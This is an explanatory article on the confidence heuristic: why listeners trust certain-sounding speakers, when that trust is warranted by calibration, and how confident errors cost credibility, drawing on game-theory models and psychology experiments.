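# The confidence heuristic and the persuasive power of certain-sounding speakers

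## What is the confidence heuristic, and when does it make sense?

The confidence heuristic is a rule of thumb by which listeners treat a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign of knowledge. People fall back on it when they must decide whom to believe and cannot check what the speakers know. Suppose a town council asks two engineers whether an old dam will survive the winter floods. One says, "It will hold." The other says, "It probably won't, though I'm far from sure." None of the councillors can read a dam survey. If they side with the first engineer because she sounds more certain, they are using the confidence heuristic.

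Both engineers are advisers. In experiments, an adviser is the person or program whose judgment a participant may use. The term also covers a public speaker whose audience must decide what to believe. Expressed confidence is how sure an adviser sounds, in words, numbers or manner, whatever the adviser privately believes. The engineer who says "It will hold" makes a categorical claim, which is stated as certain, with no probability or reservation. Her colleague makes a hedged claim, which includes its uncertainty as a word ("probably"), a number ("60%") or a range ("50 to 70%"). Public warnings of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster caused by AI systems, can take either form. For example, "Everyone dies" is a categorical claim, and "There is a 10% chance that everyone dies" is a hedged one.

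Whether the councillors choose well depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If the confident engineer is calibrated, 80% of the claims she makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true. If only 60% do, she is overconfident. Councillors who know nothing of her record may assume that her confidence matches her accuracy, which is called the presumption of calibration. They could test this assumption with accuracy feedback, information that shows whether her earlier claims were right, such as what happened to the dams she passed as safe. If the dam bursts in January, she has made a visible error, a claim that the audience comes to see as wrong.

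We can measure the engineer's success with the council by her credibility, which is how believable the councillors rate her, and her influence, which is how far they move their own answer or vote towards hers. The two can differ. A council might find the doubtful engineer more believable and still vote to leave the dam alone, because the confident engineer's "it will hold" is easier to act on than the doubtful engineer's "probably not".

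### Where the idea comes from

Two pairs of researchers separately came up with the name "confidence heuristic." J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen introduced it in *The Confidence Heuristic* (1995), a work of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what other people choose. They ran no experiment. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had students compare fictional financial advisers. The students assumed that the more confident adviser knew more and was right more often, and Price and Stone gave this habit the same name. Stone had already said in a 2001 news release from Wake Forest University, where he taught, that two people who know equally much "will be judged differently based on the confidence they exhibit."

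*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), which later tested the whole theory experimentally, reports that Price and Stone did not know of Thomas and McFadyen's 1995 paper. The two versions overlap, but Price and Stone describe only what listeners do. Thomas and McFadyen also describe how speakers express what they know, which makes their version the better place to look for a reason why the habit might be sensible. A heuristic, in the sense that the decision theorist Herbert Simon gave the word in 1957, is a rough procedure for deciding without comparing every option. It does not guarantee a correct result, so we need to ask under what conditions this one works well.

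### The 1995 model, step by step

Pulford and colleagues illustrate the model with two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between two restaurants. Both would enjoy the Thai place more, though Ben does not know it. Eating together at the Italian place is second best for both, and failing to agree and missing the meal is worst. Game theorists call this a common-interest game, meaning that one outcome is best for everyone and nobody benefits from someone else's mistake.

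Ava also has more information than Ben, who has none about either restaurant. Her sister has eaten at both and much preferred the Thai one.

Thomas and McFadyen add the restriction that the better-informed person cannot hand over the evidence directly. *The Communication and Influence of Confidence and Uncertainty* (Wesson, 2005), a doctoral thesis in psychology, gives the fullest account of this point. Thomas and McFadyen had in mind situations where people must signal the strength of their information through how they argue. Ava's case fits less well because she could just mention her sister. Recognising a face is a clearer example, since a witness may be quite sure of a face but barely able to say why.

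The remaining assumption is that speakers voice confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence. Thomas and McFadyen propose that this is a social norm. Pulford and colleagues remark that it may instead be an automatic or even instinctive pattern of behaviour, but they are firm that the heuristic works only if most people behave this way. Wesson connects it with the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 rule of conversation that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack evidence for. On that view, someone who is uncertain should say so, because leaving the doubt out suggests certainty. The presumption of calibration is the listener's expectation that speakers will do this.

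From these assumptions, Thomas and McFadyen proved that the heuristic reliably leads the pair to the best joint choice. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose a meal together is worth 2 points to each friend at the better restaurant and 1 point at the worse one, while no meal is worth 0. Ava picks the better restaurant 90% of the time, and Ben, who now has a faint hunch of his own, picks it 60% of the time. If each goes to the one they prefer without conferring, they meet at the better restaurant 54% of the time and at the worse one 4% of the time, for an average of 1.12 points each. They average 1.6 points if they always go where Ben says and 1.9 if they always go where Ava says.

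The same figures show why neither friend has a motive to bluff. If Ben exaggerates his confidence in his hunch until Ava gives way, his own average falls from 1.9 to 1.6, and hers falls too. Because they share the same interests, each has reason to express confidence honestly, which makes it sensible to follow whoever is more confident.

The heuristic matters most when reasons are hard to put into words. Pulford and colleagues point out that when a problem has a demonstrable answer, a person who has the solution can sometimes win the others over by argument without sounding sure. Social psychologists usually separate informational influence, where the content of an argument moves people, from normative influence, where people move in order to fit in. Expressed confidence doesn't fit neatly into either category. Wesson reports Thomas and McFadyen's suggestion that it conveys informational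 influence by indicating how much evidence there is without giving the listener the evidence itself.

### What following the surer adviser is worth

In the dam example, the councillors ask each engineer for a probability. When pressed, the confident engineer says she is 90% sure the dam will hold. The doubtful one is 60% sure it will not. Before hearing either engineer, the council thought the two outcomes equally likely. The engineers reached their views independently, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

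If both engineers are calibrated, then over 100 questions of this sort they are both right on 54 and both wrong on 4. The sure engineer alone is right on 36, and the doubtful engineer alone is right on 6. So they disagree on 42 questions, and the sure engineer is right on 86% of those. The same result can be worked out from odds. A probability of 90% gives odds of 9 to 1 for the sure engineer's answer, and 60% gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for the other answer, so the combined odds favour the sure engineer by 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1. In general, if the surer adviser is right with probability *p* and the doubtful one with probability *q*, the odds favour the surer adviser by *p*(1 − *q*) to *q*(1 − *p*) when they disagree.

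These calculations assume that *p* is her real accuracy. Suppose she says 90% but is right only 60% of the time, the same as her colleague. They then disagree on 48 questions in 100, and each is right on 24. Following the surer adviser on those questions is no better than tossing a coin, but the councillors, who have taken her at her word, believe their chances are 86%. The table shows how the rule becomes less useful as her accuracy falls further below the 90% she claims. The doubtful engineer is right 60% of the time throughout.

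| How often the surer adviser is really right | Chance that the surer adviser is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 90% | 86% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% |

The rule works as long as the surer adviser is the more accurate one, even if neither is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two advisers claim to be 95% and 80% sure but are right 80% and 65% of the time. Both are overconfident by 15 points, but when they disagree, the surer one is right 68% of the time. A listener who trusted their numbers would expect 83%, and so would pick the better adviser but believe her too strongly. In *The many faces of confidence*, the economist Cavalan (2026) makes a similar distinction about people's judgments of themselves. He separates overconfidence from confidence sensitivity, which is how informative confidence is about ability, and argues that a lack of sensitivity may do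 as much damage. It clearly can when someone is choosing between advisers. In the coin-toss case, the councillors' problem is that the surer adviser's extra confidence comes with no extra accuracy.

Independence also matters. If the sure engineer has already seen and properly weighed everything her colleague has seen, his dissent adds nothing and the figure stays at 90%. With more than two advisers, comparing confidence is no longer enough. Six independent, calibrated advisers who are each 60% sure outweigh one calibrated adviser who is 90% sure of the opposite, because their combined odds are about 11 to 1 (1.5 multiplied by itself six times) against 9 to 1. A listener who follows the most confident of the seven would therefore choose the less likely answer.

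A categorical claim is an extreme case of the same arithmetic. Taken literally, "it will hold" means the speaker is 100% confident. If she really were calibrated at that level, no number of doubtful colleagues could outweigh her. Few listeners take certainty that literally, but the example shows how heavily a categorical speaker relies on listeners presuming that she is calibrated.

### When the rule fails

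The model stops applying when interests diverge. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who tells a customer that "this car is good for at least five more years". He very likely knows more about the car than the customer does, which meets one of the model's conditions, but his confidence is weak evidence because he gains from a sale whether or not the car lasts. Plenty of real advisers fall somewhere between Ava and the dealer. A campaigner may share the audience's interest in safety and also want donations, attention or a particular law. Pulford and colleagues leave open whether the heuristic operates in the same way when motives are mixed.

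Confidence is a less reliable guide when the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, because it is easy to fake. The political scientist Andrew Little's central puzzle in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* is why people listen to a speaker they know is trying to change their minds. One answer he surveys is common interest. Another is costly signalling, where some messages are easier to send for a speaker who really has favourable information. A firm tone of voice doesn't qualify, but a five-year warranty on a car does, because a dealer who knows that the gearbox is failing will lose money on it. Reputation can also discourage false confidence. Thomas and McFadyen noted, in Wesson's account, that a speaker who habitually overstates may win at first but lose standing once other people notice. That threat is weak when the audience will never meet the speaker again or nobody will be able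 to check the claim.

The heuristic can also fail when a knowledgeable person sounds unsure. Wesson mentions speakers who lack self-confidence and so express less certainty than their information justifies. She also cites work suggesting that hedges often convey politeness, so listeners may mistake a courteous "I may be wrong, but" for doubt. Listeners who rely on the heuristic then turn away from the better adviser, even though no one has exaggerated.

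### Faked confidence and sincere overconfidence

The sure engineer who says 90% and is right 60% of the time might be faking or sincerely overconfident. She is faking if she privately thinks her chances are about 60% but says 90% because she wants the contract. She is sincerely overconfident if she believes the 90% and is wrong about her own reliability. Neither implies the other. An adviser who feels 60% sure, says 90%, and is right nine times in ten has misled her listeners about what she believes, but she hasn't harmed their decisions.

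The engineer who fakes confidence and the one who is sincerely overconfident are equally bad guides for the council, because the coin toss depends only on what an engineer says and how often she is right. But they call for different remedies. Better incentives restrain the faker, and asking for a warranty exposes her because she knows what it is likely to cost. The sincerely overconfident engineer will gladly sign the warranty. She tries to follow the conversational norm by expressing as much confidence as she thinks the evidence supports, so careful questioning will find no lie. Shared interests don't prevent this kind of overconfidence either. Ava could care only about her friend's enjoyment and still be far too sure of her sister's taste. In practice, faked and sincere overconfidence are not always distinct, since a person who gains by sounding sure may come to believe what she says.

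People can be overconfident without acting in bad faith or even being ignorant. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychologists grew more confident in their diagnoses as they read more of a patient's life history, but they did not become correspondingly more accurate. Wesson cites a 1998 review by Wells, Small, Penrod and colleagues in which more than three quarters of a set of American miscarriages of justice rested on extremely confident but mistaken eyewitnesses. Those cases show that a witness with no evident reason to lie can be certain, persuasive and mistaken. The figure is often read as a measure of how unreliable confident witnesses are, but it can't be one, because the sample includes only cases that had already gone wrong and leaves out every confident witness who was right.

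How miscalibrated people are depends heavily on the conditions they work under. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions about world events over three years, in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. They were overconfident by only about 3%, especially in their surest forecasts. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1%.

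Those numbers would make a presumption of calibration quite safe, but Moore and colleagues had chosen question formats and incentives, where they could, to encourage good calibration, so 3% is closer to a best case than to a typical one. They contrast it with Philip Tetlock's long-running survey of political experts, published in 2005. Those experts were persistently overconfident and predicted no better in their own fields than dilettantes did. They had no reward for accuracy, no training in probabilities and no prompt, clear feedback on their predictions. People who make public claims about dams, wars or new technologies mostly work under the same conditions, so their audiences have less reason to assume that a confident speaker is accurate.

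## Do listeners follow the more confident speaker?

Listeners usually follow the more confident speaker if they know little about the speakers and cannot work out the answer themselves. It is harder to show that the confidence itself persuades them, because people who sound sure often have better evidence too, and listeners may be responding to that evidence. Some experimenters therefore give one person better evidence and watch whether a partner follows. Others hold the quality of the advice constant and change only how sure the adviser sounds.

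### When one partner knows more

Pulford and colleagues ran the first experiments on the whole chain in the 1995 model, from knowledge to confidence to persuasion. In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick out a culprit from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture of the culprit, made with software that British police forces use. On each test trial, one partner's composite closely resembled one of the nine faces, while the other's resembled none of them.

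The partners could not see each other's composites. They talked for up to two minutes, and then each circled a face. They earned 40p each if both chose the culprit, 20p each if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

Listeners could not judge their partners by past performance. Each student had the good composite on eight trials and the poor one on eight, so neither could gain a reputation as better informed. On another seven trials, both had good composites or both had poor ones, which disguised the pattern. The researchers calculated the payments only after the last trial.

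The second experiment used an easier task. Its 82 participants, again in pairs, had to say which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. One partner's target was nearly the same size as one of the two shapes, while the other partner's was midway between them. The partners did not know that their targets differed. The third experiment used the same shapes with 78 participants, but some pairs talked face to face while others typed messages from separate rooms. In the table, the partner with strong evidence prevails when both chose the answer that evidence supported, and the partner with weak evidence prevails when they agreed on any other answer.

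| | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, in person or by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56 | 82 | 78 |
| Partner with strong evidence prevailed | 61% | 86% | 85% |
| Partner with weak evidence prevailed | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| Partners chose differently | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Average confidence with strong evidence, out of 100 | 70 | 84 | 82 |
| Average confidence with weak evidence, out of 100 | 57 | 68 | 71 |

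The 32% in the faces experiment probably overstates how often the worse-informed partner won the argument. When Pulford and colleagues gave the same materials to 32 people working alone, those with a good composite picked the intended face only 73% of the time. The partner with strong evidence may therefore have favoured an innocent face from the start in roughly a quarter of the trials. If that partner won the argument, the trial was scored as a win for the worse-informed one. With the shapes, people working alone on strong evidence were right about 90% of the time, and the better-informed partner prevailed about ten times as often as the other.

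Talking helped the worse-informed partner far more than it hurt the better-informed one. People with a poor composite picked the culprit 7% of the time alone and 60% of the time after a conversation. For people with a good composite, the rate fell from 73% to 66%.

The payments gave both partners a strong reason to agree on something. A student who thought her partner was guessing still earned 20p or 40p by going along with him, and nothing by refusing. So we can learn little about what the pairs believed from their agreement on more than nine trials in ten. But the payments favoured neither partner's answer, so they can't explain why the pairs so often chose the answer with better evidence.

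People did as well over text chat as face to face, although Pulford and colleagues had expected seeing expressions and hearing tone of voice to help. But it did matter who proposed an answer first. In the third experiment, participants made the first suggestion on 73% of the trials where they had strong evidence and on 27% of those where they had weak evidence. Participants who made the first suggestion more often also prevailed more often, with a correlation of about 0.4. Speaking first without naming an answer had no such link with prevailing. It often showed a lack of confidence, as when someone opened by asking which shape their partner preferred.

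Some of these conversations contained hardly any expressed confidence. One pair agreed on a shape with a tentative "A?", an "A" in reply and a "Yeah". A quick answer may itself be a sign of confidence, since people tend to hesitate when they are unsure. But the sign is imperfect, because the correlation was just as strong when the person who went first had weak evidence. Participants who scored high on dominance and low on openness also won more often when their evidence was weak, but personality made no difference when it was strong.

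These experiments don't isolate the effect of sounding sure, because Pulford and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence rather than confidence itself. A student with a good composite was more confident than her partner, but she was also more often right and had more to say. One student told a partner that the composite's ears were long and its hair was practically identical to that of suspect number 3, and those details might have persuaded the partner. The confidence ratings don't solve this problem either, because students gave them after talking, when those with weak evidence had already gained some confidence from their partners.

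In a 2005 experiment on what leads people to accept expert advice, Van Swol and Sniezek compared five factors that might affect whether a participant's answer matched the adviser's: the participant's trust in the adviser, the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy, any prior relationship between the two, and the participant's power to set the adviser's pay. When they considered all five together, only the adviser's confidence predicted a match.

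Trust was also linked to matching when analyzed on its own. If participants trusted confident advisers more, dropping trust from the analysis wouldn't show that it was irrelevant. The result for accuracy is more informative. Accuracy should have been the best reason to accept advice, but it didn't predict acceptance. The most plausible explanation is that participants couldn't clearly judge how accurate their advisers were. Still, these findings are correlational, and the more confident advisers may have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured.

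### When only the confidence differs

Price and Stone separated confidence from knowledge by using two fictional financial advisers who were equally knowledgeable but sounded different. Both estimated how likely each of 24 stocks was to rise, and both favored the correct outcome for the same number of stocks. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the extreme adviser was overconfident. According to the Wake Forest University release, two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the extreme adviser.

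The preference for the more confident adviser appeared in all three of Price and Stone's experiments. In the third, that adviser's confidence also raised the students' estimates of how many stocks the adviser had called correctly, so they chose without an accurate picture of either adviser's record. A true tally might have corrected students who relied on confidence only because they had no record, but here confidence had already affected the students' own count.

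Whether this preference loses the client money depends on how she uses the advice. Suppose each adviser is right on 16 stocks out of 24, but the moderate one says "67%" every time and the extreme one says "90%". A client who only wants to know whether a stock will go up or down does equally well with either. But a client who believes the 90% would be willing to risk £4 to win £1 on each stock, and over the 24 stocks she would win £16 and lose £32. If she had believed the moderate adviser's 67% instead, she would have turned down those bets.

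In Price and Stone's experiments, the advisers existed only on a screen and had nothing to gain. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) studied people trying to sell their advice. Ariely (2009) had already described the set-up in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*. Volunteers earned money by guessing the weight of people in photographs. Before each guess, they had to buy advice from one of four other volunteers.

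Each adviser had 100% to divide among several weight ranges. A cautious one might put 70% on 170 to 179 pounds and 15% on the range to either side, while a bolder one might put all 100% on 170 to 179. Before choosing, buyers saw the percentages but not the weights, so no argument or plausible-sounding answer could have swayed them. They bought more often from the advisers who concentrated their percentages on fewer ranges. Over later rounds, the advisers became increasingly precise but no more accurate.

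Buyers in this experiment had some information about past accuracy. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a 2009 news report reposted by Crossing Wall Street, reports that in later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before. The effect of confidence more than outweighed this tendency. The result is stronger in one respect than Price and Stone's, because buyers kept favouring confidence after seeing confident advisers be wrong.

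Each buyer's choice was reasonable at first, because the percentages were all a buyer had, and if advisers are calibrated, the one who says 100% is the best choice. But these choices reward advisers for overstating their confidence. If four advisers can each find the right range half the time and all say 50%, they can expect to share the customers equally. If one of them then says 70% and takes most of the trade, the others have to match or exceed it. They may all end up saying 100% while still being right half the time, and buyers can then learn nothing from the percentages, even though nobody has acted foolishly.

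Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite recent research suggesting that some advisers knowingly overstate their certainty because they expect to benefit. Van Zant (2021) remarks that most research had looked at how confidence affects people who seek advice, which left it unclear how an audience changes what advisers express. The weight-guessing experiments provide some evidence that their advisers were also exaggerating on purpose. According to the 2009 news report, the escalation disappeared when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice. If the advisers had just been growing surer with practice, the escalation should have continued without rivals.

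In Radzevick and Moore's published experiments, advisers were overconfident even when each was paired with one customer, and overconfidence helped them sell in that setting too. Competition increased their overconfidence, even when some advisers were better than others.

Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, conclude from earlier research that people infer accuracy from confidence even though the two have a "weak to nonexistent relation". That fits the weight sellers but is too sweeping as a general rule. Pulford and colleagues' students were more confident when they had better evidence, and their partners gained a good deal by following them. A major difference is that the students and their partners earned money together, whereas the weight sellers competed for customers.

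### How far a confident speaker moves people

Choosing an adviser is all-or-nothing, but listeners usually have an opinion already and can move part of the way towards someone else's. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026) reports two experiments that measured this movement in American participants.

In the first experiment, 203 people saw a picture of between 50 and 100 animals for six seconds, estimated the number and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They then saw the estimate and confidence rating of an earlier participant, or "peer", and could revise their own estimate. In the second, run in the last week of October 2020, 213 people predicted how individual states would vote in the coming presidential election. Participants and peers in this experiment rated their confidence as either low or high. The researchers paid participants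 for accuracy in both experiments.

The researchers measured influence as how far a participant moved from their first estimate towards a peer's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first says 60 animals, sees a peer's estimate of 72 and changes to 66 scores 0.5. A score of 0 means ignoring the peer, and 1 means copying them. The researchers chose peers whose estimates were a controlled distance from the participant's own, so that confident peers' estimates were not also closer or further away.

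Participants generally favoured their own opinion, with average scores of 0.37 for animals and 0.30 for the election. Confident peers moved participants further, especially those who were unsure. In the animal task, an unsure participant closed about 0.38 of the gap with an unsure peer and 0.50 with a confident one. In the example above, the participant would move by about four and a half animals with the unsure peer and six with the confident one. If the participant was confident, a confident peer added only 0.05. In the election task, a confident peer added 0.08 for unsure participants and 0.05 for confident ones.

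These effects are modest next to the lopsided results for shapes. Pulford and colleagues' participants had to agree to earn anything, and one member of each pair usually had little evidence to defend. Gradassi and colleagues' participants earned nothing for agreement itself, and most of them compromised, moving part of the way towards the peer in 72% of the rounds with animals and 60% of those with states. They copied the peer outright in only 9% and 8% of rounds, and a small group of participants did most of the copying.

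Participants knew nothing of the peers' records and learned how accurate their own estimates were only at the end. They saw only a peer's estimate and confidence rating, so they couldn't have been responding to a persuasive manner. This makes the experiments among the cleanest demonstrations that expressed confidence has an effect of its own. It is less clear that the confident peers deserved the extra weight. In the animal task, the researchers always picked a peer whose estimate lay in the direction of the true number, so listening more would tend to help whether or not the peer was confident.

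The main analysis also left out rounds in which participants moved away from the peer's estimate or went past it (8% of rounds in the first experiment and 16% in the second). The averages therefore omit any rounds in which participants reacted against an overly confident peer by moving the other way.

Surprisingly, participants in the election task moved slightly further when the peer expected the same party to win the state as they did, but whether the peer's forecast favoured the participant's own party made no clear difference. Gradassi and colleagues also conclude that, to persuade listeners who already have firm views, a speaker may have to weaken the listeners' confidence in those views, since expressing more certainty achieves little.

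The evidence on who is most susceptible is mixed. Price and Stone found a stronger preference for the extreme adviser among students who enjoyed effortful thinking, and among those who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism. In Pulford and colleagues' experiments, enjoyment of thinking made no difference to how pairs behaved. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is highly certain. These results don't necessarily conflict, because enjoying thinking and questioning first impressions may be different traits. Still, we can't safely assume that a thoughtful audience will discount confidence.

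### When a good argument wins

In most of these experiments, listeners had little chance to judge the reasons behind an answer. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier looked at problems where reasons should matter most. Psychologists call a problem intellective if someone can demonstrate the correct answer by logic or arithmetic. Judgmental problems, such as estimating a weight at a glance, are at the other end of the scale, where there is little to demonstrate.

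One of the problems concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. In the first experiment, 42 people recruited at a Paris university solved three such puzzles and then read a printed explanation from an earlier participant. The explanation contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess", and the reader knew nothing about the writer's record.

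When people who had answered wrongly read an argument for the correct answer, they changed their minds 45% of the time. Nobody who had answered correctly switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. Because the arguments gave no sign of how confident their writers were, the confidence heuristic can't explain the difference.

Perhaps only people who doubted their own answer had changed it, so in the second experiment Trouche and colleagues asked 215 people online how confident they were in their answer to a puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. The least confident participants were no more likely to change their minds than the most confident.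 Gradassi and colleagues found a quite different pattern for estimates.

Trouche and colleagues had adults, and later 10-year-olds, discuss problems in groups. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Afterwards, many participants could solve a new problem of the same type on their own. This is strong evidence that they had understood the argument, because deferring to a confident group member would not have helped them solve the new problem.

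This helps explain why groups can be much better than their members at logic puzzles. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil with the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 10 to 20% of people solve it alone, but 70 to 80% did after discussing it in small groups. Groups that merely adopted their most confident member's answer would do this well only if that member were nearly always right. But in an earlier study, people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong were still more than 80% confident in their answer.

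Trouche and colleagues also report evidence on the other side. In 1997 Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer. Across a range of problems, Zarnoth and Sniezek found that confidence predicted influence better on intellective tasks than on judgmental ones, the reverse of what a simple division between the two would suggest. Van Swol and Sniezek's study of expert advice, in which confidence was the best predictor, also used an intellective task.

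Part of the explanation may be that some people get multiple-choice questions right by luck, without having a good argument for their answer. They are likely to be unsure and can't show why they are right, so they lose to confident opponents. This makes it look as though confidence has beaten a sound argument. Trouche and colleagues avoided this problem by using free-response questions in the first experiment and checking participants' justifications in the others.

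The correct argument may also never be voiced. Trouche and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Aramovich and Larson, who found that a person who was alone in having the correct answer, but was not very confident, tended not to voice it. Confidence can therefore decide the outcome before anyone weighs the reasons. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

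Trouche and colleagues chose their problems to test whether arguments could prevail under favourable conditions. Their results show that people can judge an argument on its merits and largely ignore confidence, but not how often they do so in ordinary disagreements, where the correct answer may be harder to prove and the person who has it may keep quiet.

Confidence, then, has the clearer advantage in judgments of size, weight or number. Pulford and colleagues saw signs of this. The better-informed partner prevailed more often when students compared shapes, which gave them little to talk about, than when they could discuss ears and eyebrows at length. But the shape task was also easier and offered two choices instead of nine, which could also explain the result.

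Arguments can outweigh confidence when a problem has a demonstrable answer and somebody understands it, speaks up and has time to explain it to people who can follow. Whether these conditions are met depends partly on the audience. The two engineers could check each other's calculations about the dam, but the councillors could not.

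## What happens when a confident speaker is shown to be wrong?

When a speaker is shown to be wrong, she usually loses more credibility if she was sure of what she said than if she had expressed doubt, even if the mistake doesn't concern her main claim. The councillors can't find out whether the dam will hold until the winter floods arrive, but they can look up the year of its last inspection. If the confident engineer told them firmly that it was 2019 and the file shows 2016, they may start to doubt the rest of what she said. Psychologists have found this effect repeatedly, often in experiments where people read courtroom testimony, though confident speakers sometimes escape it.

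### An error about a side detail

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus break-in. In two versions, the key prosecution witness said he was absolutely certain of his testimony, and in the other two he admitted that he wasn't. In one confident version and one uncertain version, the witness also made an error, saying the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half before the time the victim gave.

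Students found the witness more credible if he was certain, except when he made the error, in which case they found him more credible if he was uncertain. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, adds that the verdicts were similar, with the uncertain witness who made a mistake as likely to produce a guilty verdict as the certain witness who made none. However, only about a dozen of the 48 students read each of the four versions.

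In the second experiment, 103 participants read the testimony of two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of the same car accident. Each witness also mentioned the weather and what he had been doing earlier that day. One was sure about everything, and the other was sure about everything except his earlier activities. Participants first rated the fully confident witness as more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about their earlier activities, and rated the credibility of both again.

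Once participants learned of the error, they no longer found the confident witness more credible than the other. According to Jarrett, they found the other witness more credible, while Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, a master's thesis that reviews this research, describes the two as about equally credible. Both agree that the error hurt the confident witness more. The two witnesses had been right and wrong about the same things, so the number of mistakes can't explain the difference.

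### Calibration or modesty?

After seeing that witnesses can be wrong, the participants might simply have preferred whichever one claimed less, regardless of whether he was unsure about the right things. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) tested this with two more experiments about a car accident.

In the first study, MacCoun and colleagues added a witness who was unsure of a detail that turned out to be right and sure of one that turned out to be wrong. He was as modest as a witness who had hedged about the mistaken detail, but participants couldn't use his doubts to tell where he was mistaken. If they had cared only about modesty, they should have treated the two witnesses alike. The researchers concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom participants found credible, and that credibility depended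 on whether a witness's confidence matched his accuracy.

The second experiment, with 105 participants, changed the reason for the error. Both witnesses identified the same man as the passenger in one of the cars, one confidently and the other with some doubt. When participants learned that he was the wrong man, they lowered their ratings of the confident witness. They then learned that the man had an identical twin, who was probably the real passenger. According to Lebensfeld, their ratings of the confident witness's credibility, likeability and honesty returned to their original levels. The witness was still wrong, so the participants can't have been judging him on accuracy alone. They seem to have considered whether he had good reason to be sure.

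Tenney later found a similar pattern outside the courtroom. Her doctoral dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge* (2011), describes experiments about interviews in which observers valued people who knew their own strengths and weaknesses, not just people who were modest.

Judging calibration takes more work than noticing confidence or counting mistakes, because the listener has to remember which claims the speaker was sure of and check whether they were right. Young children don't appear to do this. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged 5 and 6 used a speaker's confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only the adults discredited speakers whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

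### How one wrong detail can weaken the main claim

Tenney's explanation is that listeners presume a speaker is calibrated, meaning that the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy, only until they get evidence for or against it.

Suppose an engineer says she is 95% sure that a dam will hold. A councillor thinks there is an 80% chance that she is calibrated, meaning that she is right 95% of the time when she says she is 95% sure, and a 20% chance that she is a bluffer, who is right half the time however sure she sounds. Of 1,000 such engineers, 800 would be calibrated and 200 would be bluffers. About 760 of the calibrated engineers and 100 of the bluffers would be right. That makes 860 out of 1,000, so the councillor should be 86% confident that the dam will hold.

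Now suppose each engineer also says she is 95% sure of the year of the last inspection, and the councillor checks the file. Of the 800 calibrated engineers, 40 have the year wrong, and so do 100 of the 200 bluffers. If an engineer is among these 140, the chance that she is calibrated falls from 80% to 29%. Of the 140, 88 are right about the dam (38 calibrated engineers and 50 bluffers), so the councillor's confidence that it will hold should fall to 63%.

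If the engineers had instead said they were only 60% sure of the year, 320 of the calibrated ones would have been wrong, along with the same 100 bluffers, so most of the people who made the mistake would have been calibrated. The main claim would be right for 304 of those 320 and for 50 of the bluffers, or 354 out of 420, so belief in it would fall only to 84%.

| What the councillor finds about the side detail | Chance that the engineer is calibrated | Belief that the dam will hold |
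|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 86% |
| Stated at 95%, right | 88% | 90% |
| Stated at 95%, wrong | 29% | 63% |
| Stated at 60%, right | 83% | 87% |
| Stated at 60%, wrong | 76% | 84% |

The engineer loses much more credibility from a confident mistake than she gains from a confident success. The councillor starts with odds of 4 to 1 that she is calibrated. Each correct detail stated at 95% multiplies those odds by 1.9, because a calibrated engineer is right 95% of the time and a bluffer 50%. Each wrong detail divides them by 10, because a calibrated engineer is wrong 5% of the time and a bluffer 50%. After one mistake, she would need four correct details in a row to recover.

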